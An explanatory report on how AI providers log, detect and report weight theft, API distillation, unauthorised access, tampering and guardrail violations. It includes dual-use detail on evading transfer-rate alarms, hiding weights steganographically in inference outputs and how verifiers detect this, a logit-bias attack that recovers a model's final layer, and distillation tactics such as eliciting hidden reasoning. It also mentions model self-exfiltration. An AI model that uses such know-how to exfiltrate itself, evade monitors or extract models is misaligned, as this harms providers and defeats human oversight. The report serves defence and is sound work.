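# Logging and Reporting the Theft, Extraction and Unauthorised Access of AI Models

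## What is being protected and which events count

Logging and reporting means keeping records of who accesses an AI model and what they do with it, and telling others when someone steals, copies, alters or misuses it. The work falls mainly on the provider, a company that develops a model or makes it available to others. The provider holds the model's weights and controls access to its outputs, and outsiders want both. Attackers reach them by different routes, and detecting each kind of attack requires different records.

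### Weights and the API

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts to improve a model's outputs, so the finished weights contain most of what the developer paid for. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, compared the costs of producing and using them in a study of how to protect weights. Producing GPT-4's weights reportedly cost 78 million dollars, while running such a model cost, on the estimate RAND used, less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). These prices are out of date, but they show why a thief would rather steal the weights than repeat the training. Besides the weights, the thief needs only computers and the model's architecture, the structure that the numbers fit into. RAND thought that an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights.

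Whoever holds a full copy of the weights can run the model without the provider. The provider has no account to close and no log of what the holder asks. It also cannot recall the copy, since it does not know how many further copies exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares stolen weights with weights that a developer publishes, and adds that stolen weights might come without any of the mitigations.

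An API (application programming interface) lets customers send requests to a model on the provider's servers and receive its outputs without holding the weights. Because every request passes through those servers, the provider can limit or cut off a customer's use, but it cannot take back outputs it has already delivered. Those outputs can be used to train another model, a technique called distillation. Distillation is legitimate when the provider permits it, and many developers distil their own large models into smaller ones. Without permission, it is a form of model extraction. Closing an attacker's accounts stops the supply of new outputs but does not undo what the second model has already learned from the collected ones.

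Stealing a model's weights can move far more data out of a company than collecting the model's answers. In a hypothetical case, a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. A million answers of a thousand words each, at about six bytes a word, fill six gigabytes, roughly a three-hundredth as much. An alarm on large outbound transfers might catch the theft of the weights, but it would not catch the collection of answers, which leave the company as ordinary customer traffic.

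Public evidence for the two losses is uneven. RAND wrote in 2024 that one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly in at least one case, and arguably two, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both can be right, because weights can leak without being stolen. A more recent case, at Fireworks AI, comes closer to a documented theft. The American company, which runs models for other businesses, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. A Taiwanese news report, *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), says the intruders gained access to incomplete model weights belonging to some customers. An English-language report, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), mentions datasets and "other AI-related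 data" but not weights.

Claims about extraction through the API are much firmer. Toner (2026), a researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate that there was strong evidence that Chinese AI companies were using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made the same accusation in a joint advisory and described the activity as industrial in scale, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

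### Five kinds of event

Weight exfiltration is the transfer of model weights out of secure storage by a person or model not authorised to move them. Accidental transfers count, such as when an employee publishes a folder containing weights by mistake. The definition also covers a model that copies itself or arranges to keep running outside its provider's control, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of European law, describes as self-exfiltration. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, providers of the most capable models should guard against self-exfiltration.

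Model extraction is learning a model's parameters or copying its abilities by sending it requests and studying the outputs. Unauthorised access is the use of a model, account or system by someone who has no right to it, whether or not that person copies anything. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes an example in which outsiders reached Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos through a contractor's access, reportedly to build simple websites.

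Tampering is an unauthorised change to a model's weights, training data, system prompt, safety filters or serving code. The system prompt is the standing instructions that guide the model's behaviour, and the serving code is the software that runs the model for customers. A guardrail violation is a request or output that gets past the measures meant to stop harmful use, or a failed attempt to get past them. Because failed attempts count, this category will usually hold far more entries than the other four.

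| Kind of event | Invented example | Where it leaves traces |
|---|---|---|
| Weight exfiltration | An intruder uses an engineer's stolen login to copy a model file to a rented server overnight. | Access log of the weight storage; records of outbound network traffic |
| Model extraction | Forty linked accounts collect two million worked answers to programming problems and train a rival model on them. | API request log; account and payment records |
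| Unauthorised access | A former contractor finds that her key still works and asks an unreleased model to write a web page. | Login and key-management records |
| Tampering | An intruder edits the system prompt so that a shopping assistant recommends a fraudulent shop. | Change history of prompts and code; file hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents) |
| Guardrail violation | A user disguises a request for a poison recipe as a scene in a play, and the model answers part of it. | Safety-filter results; stored prompts and outputs |

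One attack can belong to several categories. The September advisory, as quoted by Defense One (2026), describes companies sending distillation requests through APIs, cloud providers and resellers "to gain unauthorized access". By that description, the same traffic is both model extraction and unauthorised access. A provider that allows only one label per case will leave out one of these, and its later counts of both categories will be wrong.

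An incident record is also more useful if it states what the evidence does not support. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for the public, found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials and, separately, no evidence of tampering with its public models. Users of those models care mostly about the second finding, and how far they can rely on it depends on whether the company had records that would have shown tampering.

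Legal texts categorise these events differently. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, an explanatory paragraph in the EU's AI Act, says the dangers providers should consider include accidental leakage, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, unauthorised access and model theft. It does not specifically mention extraction through the API or tampering, but its general mention of cyberattacks could cover both.

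### Events, near misses and incidents

An event is anything recorded, including ordinary logins. A near miss is an event that could have done serious harm but did not. An incident is an event that breached security or did harm. The severity of an incident is a separate judgement, and statutes set their own thresholds for what a company must report.

How a provider classifies an exposure depends on its access log as well as on the mistake. Suppose a wrong setting leaves a folder of weights open to the internet for an hour. If the log for that hour is complete and shows no outside reader, the provider has had a near miss. If the log shows a download from an unknown address, the provider has had an incident. If logging was off, the provider cannot tell which happened, and it would be prudent to assume an incident.

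Writers use these words differently. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count both near misses and harmful events as incidents. Their scheme also has two earlier stages, a hazard, which is a condition of the system, and a situation, which arises once that condition meets an outside environment. The open folder might count as a situation in their scheme and a near miss in another. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, so anyone comparing two companies' incident counts has to check first whether both include near misses.

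### Records and their purposes

A log is a system's running record of what happens in it, usually with one timestamped line per action. Systems overwrite or delete most log lines after a while. An evidence artefact is a preserved record, such as a log extract, file hash or disk image (an exact copy of a whole disk), that investigators can use to reconstruct an incident. An indicator of compromise is an observable trace, such as an address, file hash or credential, that suggests a particular intrusion. For example, if a log line shows that an unknown address downloaded a model file, staff can copy the relevant extract and store it securely as an artefact. The address is an indicator, and another company can search for it in its own logs without seeing the extract.

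Attackers can change a network address in minutes. A behavioural indicator is a pattern of activity, such as round-the-clock use by many linked accounts, that suggests an attack without relying on a fixed trace like an address. Such patterns often lead investigators to an account cluster, a group of accounts that seem to be run by one operator because they share payment details, network addresses, timing or prompts. Many reports describe what the attacker did using the shared vocabulary of MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques used to attack AI systems. RAND drew on ATLAS but built its own list of attack routes because it wanted to concentrate on the theft of weights.

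A provider keeps logs for four purposes: to detect that an attack is under way or has taken place; to reconstruct what the attacker did, in what order, and what left the company; to report to authorities, customers and partners the facts they need, in time for them to act; and to attribute the activity to whoever was behind it. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) addresses most of these purposes. It requires operators to log system and user actions to support compliance, investigations and vulnerability repair, and it recommends that they analyse the logs for anomalies and breaches. It does not mention attribution separately, though an investigation may include it.

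A record can be useful for one purpose and worthless for another. Imagine a provider that stores only the number of requests each account sends per hour. One night an account that normally sends 200 requests an hour sends 90,000. The provider can detect the change from the count but cannot reconstruct what happened, because it has stored no prompts or answers. The customer may have launched a popular app, or someone may be harvesting worked solutions in chemistry. Storing the text would settle that question but might not identify the operator. If the requests came through a reseller, the provider sees only the reseller's account, and the September advisory warns of resellers whose systems automatically obscure details about their users. A report to an authority will often also need the time at which staff recognised the attack, which the request log will not contain unless someone writes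 it down.

The Fireworks case shows how long it can take to work out what was accessed after a break-in is detected. The company discovered unauthorised use of its internal credentials on 6 October 2026, and its first notice said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. By 9 November its updated notice included both. Some of this was new damage, because the attackers had returned on 24 October through a cloud supplier. The delay is clearer in the case of one customer, the workplace software company Notion, which knew about the break-in for most of a week before it knew what it had lost. According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026), Fireworks told its partners of the unauthorised access on 2 November, when it believed that only synthetic test data was affected. Four days later it warned that the attackers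 might have real customer records, and it did not confirm the list until 8 November.

The same case also shows the risk of storing everything. The attackers took Notion users' saved chat transcripts, which contained whatever people had typed, possibly including passwords. Most of the transcripts did not include the author's name or workspace number, which limited the harm. A provider that keeps full prompts for reconstruction creates a similar store, which it also has to protect. Legal risk may be another reason to keep less. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms that fear litigation sometimes reduce their documentation on purpose.

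### Attacks on models in the incident-reporting literature

Much of the writing on AI incident reporting focuses on harm done by models and leaves out attacks on them. Wei and Heim, for example, limit their November 2025 paper to safety and rights incidents caused by general-purpose AI. They explicitly exclude security incidents in which outsiders compromise the AI system, noting that the two kinds of incident can be related but that security incidents may need different processes and frameworks.

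One of Wei and Heim's main lessons from other industries is to collect reports from many kinds of witness. In American aviation, an estimated 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the regulator's reporting systems, in which at least ten other channels supplement the main one. A person harmed by a chatbot's advice can complain, and so can a doctor or a relative. But almost nobody outside the provider can witness the copying of a file from its storage. The provider's own log may be the only record, and if it is missing, extra reporting channels will not make up for it.

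*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, finds the same gap in incident response. It argues that established practice already covers data leaks and privacy breaches, but that model theft and attacks on a model's integrity fall largely outside existing frameworks, with no clear way to detect or attribute them.

Some work partly fills this gap. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a proposal for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), lists earlier work centred on security, including work by MITRE and a proposed minimum set of facts for reporting AI vulnerabilities. It finds little that deals specifically with agents. It suggests recording what an agent reads from and writes to its memory, which could expose tampering. It also suggests recording which system delegated each task and to which other system, which could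 help trace where a breach began. Wei and Heim note that the US AI Action Plan of 2025 recommends building federal capacity for AI incident response, and they read this recommendation as mostly about security.

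## Recording access to model weights and their movement

A provider usually keeps many copies of a model's weights. Some are left over from training, testers use others, and each inference server (a machine that runs the model for customers) loads its own. A thief needs only one complete copy, so the access records have to cover all of them, including forgotten ones.

### Security levels and the EU code

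Much of the writing on weight security uses the scale from RAND's 2024 study, which defined five categories of attacker and five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is meant to withstand a more capable category of attacker. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) summarises the levels as follows.

| Level | Attackers whom such a system can probably stop |
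|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or take whatever target is easy (most attempts) |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations (most attempts) |
| SL5 | The most capable of those institutions in their top-priority operations (most attempts; the claim need only be plausible) |

The study also identified 38 attack routes and estimated which attackers could use each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the study.

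RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends this framework to the ideas behind a model, with 44 attack routes and five levels of its own. These ideas are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some can leak in a short conversation. Weights are easier to monitor because they are large files in places the provider can list. RAND also studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors enforce security standards, and found that a working regime needs capable institutions, clear requirements, checks on compliance and means of enforcement.

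In Europe the main text is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which providers may choose to sign. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to protect the most capable models against theft and unauthorised access. A signatory first sets a security goal, which names the attackers its measures should stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders. Signatories have to explain to the EU's AI Office how their measures meet the goal. The code cites RAND's study as an example of relevant guidance but does not prescribe one of its levels. The commitment lasts until the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

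An appendix to the code lists the measures. For unreleased weights, a signatory should:

- keep a secure internal registry of every device and location that holds them;
- control access on those devices and raise an alert when someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage;
- encrypt weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys in a dedicated security chip;
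- decrypt them only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off;
- restrict physical access to data centres and search them for people who should not be there;
- authorise only the people and software that need access, and review the list at least every six months;
- limit the rate at which interfaces to the weights can send data out.

To protect against insiders, the appendix adds background checks, staff training and periodic integrity tests. Its measures also include isolated environments around models, to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration, and intrusion detection on all networks and devices. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

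The appendix does not specify which events an access log should contain or which fields each entry needs. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the controls the company introduced in May 2025, mentions central logging and automated alerts but does not specify these details either. A provider therefore has to work out what to log from the routes a thief could take.

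### From the training cluster to outside hosts

When a model is trained on a cluster (a large group of machines that share the work), its weights sit unencrypted in the machines' memory. Someone who logs in to one of those machines can copy them without touching the storage system, so the storage log won't record the copying. The provider should therefore record every login to the cluster and every job started on it, along with the person responsible for each. It should also record every checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights that the cluster saves periodically during training.

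Most people would expect a theft to happen in checkpoint storage, and its log should cover reads, copies, exports and failed attempts. It should also cover permission changes, because an intruder with an administrator's password can grant an ordinary account access to the weights, copy them, and withdraw the access an hour later. A log of reads alone would show only an authorised account reading a file. If the files are encrypted, the system that issues the keys needs a log too. A stolen file is of little use without its key, so a copy followed by a request for the key is far more serious than a copy alone.

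Testers often mount the weights to evaluate a model, which means attaching a storage volume to a machine so that its programs can read the files as if they were local. The storage system may record the mount but not the reads that follow, in which case the testing machine has to record them. Testers also run models that can execute code. If the model's programs run under the tester's account, nobody can later tell whether the tester or the model opened a file, so the model needs a separate identity in the log.

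Inference servers load the weights whenever they start, which may happen hundreds of times a day. A read is not suspicious by itself, so staff have to compare reads with the record of planned launches. A read should trigger an alert if it matches no planned launch or if it comes from any program other than the one that serves the model.

The last stage is a cloud company or partner that runs the model on its own machines, where the provider may not control the logs at all. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent security controls, including audit logging, protection against insiders and an approval step for model deployments. If the contract only requires the host to keep logs, the provider has to rely on the host for them after a break-in. The provider is safer if it receives a copy of each entry as the host writes it, and a regular signal that the logging still works. Attackers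 do use this route; the second break-in at Fireworks AI came through a cloud supplier.

At every stage, the log should go to a store that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones, and the people with access to the weights should not administer the store. Otherwise an intruder who reaches the weights can also remove the evidence.

### The fields of an access record

One invented entry illustrates the fields. It records a copy that a program on a testing machine made at night.

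| Field | Invented entry | What investigators learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 02:14:07 UTC | The order of events across different machines |
| Action and result | Copy, succeeded | Whether data moved or an attempt failed |
| Identity | Account "eval-runner", started by J. Okafor | Which person is responsible for the program |
| Device and program | Testing machine 112, file-copy tool | Whether this machine and program should handle weights |
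| Model version and files | Checkpoint 48, files 1 to 20 | Which model, and which part of it |
| Bytes | 200 GB | How much moved |
| Destination | Rented storage outside the company | Whether the copy left the provider's control |
| Approval | None | Who agreed, for what purpose and until when |

Companies' access logs most often lack the user's identity, because automated jobs run under shared accounts. If an entry names only "eval-runner", any of fifty engineers could have started the job. The model version field should include a hash of each file, so that investigators can tell which contents moved even if someone renamed the file.

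The approval field can be filled in only if the developer has a system for approving access. At Anthropic in May 2025, an employee who needed access to weights had to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and obtain a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The access then expired automatically. According to Anthropic, this makes the theft of any one account less likely to expose the weights and leaves fewer sessions to monitor.

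An approval records what someone said they would do, so it is most useful when the log links it to what they did. If an engineer has permission to inspect one damaged file but reads all hundred files, every read still falls within an approved session. The excess is visible only when the stated purpose is compared with the amount of data read. This comparison can be automated if every log entry in the session includes the approval's reference number and the approval states how much data the engineer expects to read.

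Two-person approval does little against an employee with a plausible reason for access. Anthropic distinguished "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, from "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access or can request it for a limited time. In its security standard, it promised robust controls against basic insiders but declared sophisticated ones out of scope. By that definition, everyone who can use the approval system is a sophisticated insider. The access log may be the main safeguard against them, and it works mostly by making them easier to catch afterwards.

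### The inventory of copies

An access log records actions, so a stored copy of the weights that nobody uses adds no entries to it. Suppose an engineer backs up a checkpoint to a removable disk in January and puts the disk in a cupboard. If a visitor steals the disk in March, the log will look the same as if it were still there. The provider can discover the loss only if it has a list of copies that includes the disk and someone checks the cupboard.

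Staff could build such a list from the log by adding up every copy and subtracting every deletion, but only if the log goes back to the first checkpoint, covers every system that ever held weights and still contains all its entries. Few logs meet these conditions, because systems overwrite old entries and people make copies on systems without logging. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers still sometimes keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

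The registry in the EU code would meet this need if the provider kept it current. For each copy, it should give the model version, device, location, person responsible, purpose, decryption key and deletion deadline. Each deletion should leave a record of who carried it out and how they confirmed it. Backups and compressed or adapted versions also count as copies.

The provider then has to check the registry against the copies that actually exist, looking for both missing and unregistered ones. Suppose the registry lists 60 copies of a model and a search of every known device finds 59. The missing copy may have been carelessly deleted, but until someone shows that, it is a possible theft. If the search finds 61, somebody made a copy outside the approved process, and the provider should find out whether they made others. A network search will not find disconnected disks, so removable media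 need a physical count.

### Outbound volume and the time a theft takes

Large weight files take time to move, which helps the defender. The time in seconds is the file size in bytes times eight, divided by the connection speed in bits per second. One terabyte therefore takes 8,000 seconds at one gigabit per second. The table gives the times for slower connections and for a smaller copy, assuming that the thief uses the connection without pause.

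| Speed | Data moved per day | Time for 1 TB | Time for 250 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 10.8 TB | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 108 GB | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 10.8 GB | 93 days | 23 days |

At the fastest speed, an alert that staff read the next morning comes too late, so the system has to measure traffic over minutes and block the transfer automatically. At the slowest speed, the thief sends less than half a gigabyte an hour, which would probably never trigger an hourly alarm, so the provider needs a counter that adds up traffic over weeks.

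The delay a limit imposes on a thief depends on its window. A thief who knows that the alarm sounds at 50 GB an hour can stay just below that rate and take the whole terabyte in about 20 hours. If the limit is 50 GB in any 30 days, the same theft takes about 600 days. A limit of *B* bytes per window of length *W* stretches the theft of *S* bytes to at least *S* × *W* / *B*, so a provider can calculate the limit from the delay it wants. The window should roll forward continuously. If the counter resets on the first of each month, a thief can send 50 GB on the last day of one month and another 50 GB the next day.

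A limit on outgoing data must be high enough to allow legitimate traffic, so it works best around the storage area, where few transfers should leave and each can be approved. Staff can subtract the approved transfers and count only the rest. They also need totals for each account, each destination and the whole company, because a thief can split the weights across many small transfers. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a one-terabyte model, that is 100 megabytes per server, which takes 13 minutes to send even at 1 Mbit/s, and only the company-wide total would look unusual.

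Anthropic introduced limits of this kind, which it called preliminary, in May 2025. It hoped eventually to set them so low that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before someone noticed, even after breaking deeply into its systems. In the announcement, Anthropic described the limits as more specific to protecting weights than its other controls, many of which follow common security practice. It also reported that setting the limits required staff to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved detection generally.

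The calculation overstates the delay if the thief takes less than the full file. Engineers routinely store weights with fewer bits per number to make models cheaper to run, though this usually reduces quality. Cutting 16 bits to 4 shrinks one terabyte to the 250 GB in the table's last column, so a limit designed around the full size would give a quarter of the intended delay. If the company built its model by adding a small set of new weights to a public model, the thief may need only the new weights, which could take up less than a gigabyte. Checkpoints also often include data needed only to continue training, which a thief can leave behind.

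The access record should list files as well as bytes, because part of a model may not run at all and byte counts do not show which part a thief has. The intruders at Fireworks AI reportedly reached incomplete weights, and judging such a loss requires knowing which files they opened. Outbound network counters will not register the theft of a disk, even one holding a terabyte of data.

A long delay also helps only if the weights lose their value in the meantime. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that if a leak takes months or years, the stolen model may no longer be valuable to the thief. That is plausible when the thief is a commercial rival, but less reassuring when the model can help someone build a weapon, because it will still have that ability after a better model comes out.

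### Leaks through a model's answers

Volume limits do not suit inference servers, whose purpose is to send data out. An intruder who controls such a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography. Rinberg and colleagues consider a service that sends 1,000 GB of text a day. If the intruder could use all of that text, it could hold a one-terabyte model in about a day's output. Simple filters for long strings of numbers, or for text to which another language model assigns low probability, would stop only clumsy attempts.

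The defence relies on repeating the model's work. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using randomness generated from a starting number called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, a second machine should choose almost exactly the same tokens. The provider therefore logs each prompt, answer and seed, along with the model release and code version. An isolated verification server repeats a random sample of the logged requests, and the security team examines any large differences. The sample must stay secret, because an intruder who knew which answers would be checked would use only the others. Checking takes less computation than answering, because the verifier can process a finished answer in one pass.

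Honest servers can produce different tokens from the same seed. Their chips may add numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the rounding and can let a token that was almost tied for first place win. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely an honest server would be to produce each token with the given seed. They classify a token as safe if it is likely enough, suspicious if it is unlikely but still among the model's top choices, and dangerous otherwise.

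The paper tests the method on 500 prompts from a public collection of conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens from four open models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, it calculates that an intruder who avoids detection could use less than 0.5 per cent of the channel, so the theft that took a day would take more than 200 days. No attacker could go faster under the paper's assumptions, and real leaks should be much slower, according to the paper. But it makes the demanding assumptions that nobody has compromised the verifier or the log and that the server has no other way of sending data out. The paper also gives its rate of false alarms inconsistently, as below one in a hundred in one place and one in ten thousand in another. That difference determines whether the alarm is usable for a service that checks a large volume of traffic.

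The 2025 paper left each provider to decide how to turn verdicts on single tokens into an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried the simplest rule, which is to raise the alarm at the first dangerous token. The rule set off an alarm on at least 98 per cent of honest streams of 250 answers with every model, and on none of the streams from an attacker who did not know the seed. This is a failure of one way of using the method, but it does mean that the 200-fold slowdown did not come with a working alarm.

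Their replacement judges whole answers and collects evidence over time. The verifier notes whether an answer contains a token that differs from the expected one, and how clearly the expected token had won. A difference at a near-tie is probably rounding, while a difference where one token was far ahead is hard to explain innocently. The team first measures how often honest answers contain such differences and takes a cautious upper estimate, *q*. A running score starts at 1, and each new answer multiplies it by

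1 + λ(*A* − *q*),

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a difference and 0 if it does not, and λ is a weight that the system fixes before it sees the answer. For honest traffic the multiplier averages at most 1, so the score seldom grows. The system keeps seven scores, for differences of increasing clarity, and sounds the alarm when their average reaches 200. A mathematical result called Ville's inequality puts the chance that honest traffic ever gets there at no more than 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. With an equal allowance for a mistake in measuring *q*, the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent.

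On four open models, this method caught every stream from an attacker without the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed can make the changes look like rounding. Against this attacker, the method caught every stream that leaked 0.026 bits per token from Qwen3-32B, after a median of 85 answers. It caught none from Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030 bits per token, because that model's normal answers differ more often. The seed therefore needs the same protection as a password. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that the guarantee holds only while the model, the serving software and the mix of prompts stay as they were during calibration. A provider that updates its servers every week might have to recalibrate every week.

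Stealing a whole model at the undetected rate would be slow. At 0.030 bits per token, one terabyte needs about 260 trillion tokens, which would take the service with 1,000 GB of traffic a day almost three years to send if each token takes four bytes of text. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each, and an intruder who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only that key. This is a strong reason to keep keys in a security chip that the server's own software cannot read, as the EU code calls for, and to treat any compromise of an inference server as a possible loss of every secret stored on it.

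## What extraction through an API looks like in the records

Each request in an extraction campaign may look like an ordinary customer's. Staff can usually detect the campaign only by looking at many requests together, so the provider needs records that let them do this.

### How answers become training data

To distill a model, an operator first chooses an ability to copy, such as fixing errors in software. The operator writes a prompt template for it, and a program fills the template with thousands of different problems and sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher. The program saves the answers and discards duplicates and poor ones, leaving a set of problems that are each paired with a good answer.

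The operator then trains a weaker model, the student, on these pairs, using a method called supervised fine-tuning. The training software calculates a penalty, −ln *p*, for each token of the teacher's answer, where *p* is the probability the student assigns to that token. The penalty is about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1 and about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9. The software adjusts the student's weights to lower the average penalty, and the student gradually comes to produce answers similar to the teacher's, including to problems that were not in the collection.

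Answers that include the reasoning are especially useful for training a student model, because it can learn the steps as well as the result. Providers often restrict access to a model's reasoning for this reason. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), one Chinese laboratory got round this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

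The teacher can also score the student's answers against a rubric. The student writes several answers to each problem, and the training software makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This form of reinforcement learning needs many problems, which the operator can also ask the teacher to write.

These uses leave different traces. Requests for worked solutions tend to have short prompts and long answers, while grading requests have long prompts and answers that may be only a number. An alarm for unusually long outputs would miss a grading campaign, so the log should record input and output tokens separately.

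### Recovering a model's parameters

A distilled student has its own weights and often a different architecture. It imitates the teacher on the kinds of task it was trained on and may be much worse at others. Recovering parameters means calculating the teacher's weights from its outputs.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than 20 dollars. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than 2,000 dollars.

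The attack uses the shape of that layer. Before choosing a token, a language model has condensed the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, *x*. The final layer multiplies this list by a matrix *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and produces a score for every token:

*z* = *Wx*.

Ada's vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, but *h* was only 1,024. Every list of 50,000 scores was therefore a mixture of the same 1,024 lists, the columns of *W*. An attacker who collects the scores for more than 1,024 prompts can find *h* by calculating how many of the score lists are independent. The same calculation recovers *W*, except that its columns are mixed together in an unknown way.

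The API returned the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the score of any token. An attacker could raise an unlikely token's score until it appeared among the top few, read its probability and subtract the adjustment to recover its original score. If each request reveals four new scores, a list of 50,000 takes 12,500 requests. In the log, these requests would all have the same prompt and one token of output, and only the adjustments would differ. A provider that stores the text of requests but not their settings would see 12,500 identical entries.

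After the researchers disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make it harder. One effective restriction is to stop customers from combining score adjustments with reported probabilities. Such restrictions do little against distillation, which can work with plain text alone. Distillation is the more serious commercial threat, because the final layer is only a small part of a large model and cannot run by itself. The attacks that the companies reported in 2026 were distillation.

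### The disclosures of February 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with Claude. The company broke down the campaigns as follows.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought | Signs in the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading against rubrics; inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions | Synchronised accounts with identical patterns and shared payment methods |
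| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; computer use and vision; later, reasoning traces | Hundreds of accounts of different types, on several access routes |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding; tool use and orchestration | Nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release |

MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1 per cent. A provider ranking the campaigns by volume would have put DeepSeek's last, even though DeepSeek asked for the reasoning that providers try to protect.

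Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the laboratories used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of fraudulent accounts on Anthropic's API and on cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, replaced any that Anthropic closed, and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

Anthropic also published an approximate example of the prompts. In it, the user tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with complete and transparent reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it, all aimed at the same narrow ability, arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

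Google and OpenAI made similar claims that month. Google reported an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, less than a hundredth of Anthropic's total, according to Uren (2026) in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*. Google blamed private companies and researchers, and said it had not seen government-linked hacking groups directly attack frontier models in the activity it described, according to security commentator Wes (2026) in *The Model Was Not Breached. It Was Mined*.

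Just Security, a law and policy journal, quotes OpenAI as telling a US House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs automatically and used third-party routers to get round OpenAI's access restrictions. These routers hid where the requests came from.

The three accounts agree on the general method, but the companies all have a commercial interest in the matter, and outsiders cannot inspect their logs. Anthropic also used its findings to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. Its figures indicate how much traffic it linked to each laboratory, but they do not establish how much the laboratories' models improved as a result, because a provider's logs do not record what happens to an answer after it leaves the provider's servers.

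### Counting by account and by cluster

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, but an active customer could easily make that many in a month.

In a later case, Anthropic told two US senators in June 2026 that operators linked to Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude AI model* (Avcioglu, 2026). Each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges over the 45 days, or 26 a day. Together, the accounts averaged 640,000 requests a day, more than seven every second.

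The average account in the Alibaba campaign sent about 25 requests a day, so it would not be investigated if the provider's threshold were 500. Lowering the threshold to 25 would flag many of the campaign's accounts, along with a large number of ordinary customers. If staff instead group accounts by shared payment details, they need to find only part of the network. A group of 250 accounts, 1 per cent of the total, would send about 6,400 requests a day, and staff could then check whether the group's prompts followed the same template.

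Some accounts may be much busier than an overall average suggests. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came from hundreds of accounts, presumably fewer than a thousand, so those accounts averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. Limits on individual accounts are still worth having because they might have caught some of these accounts.

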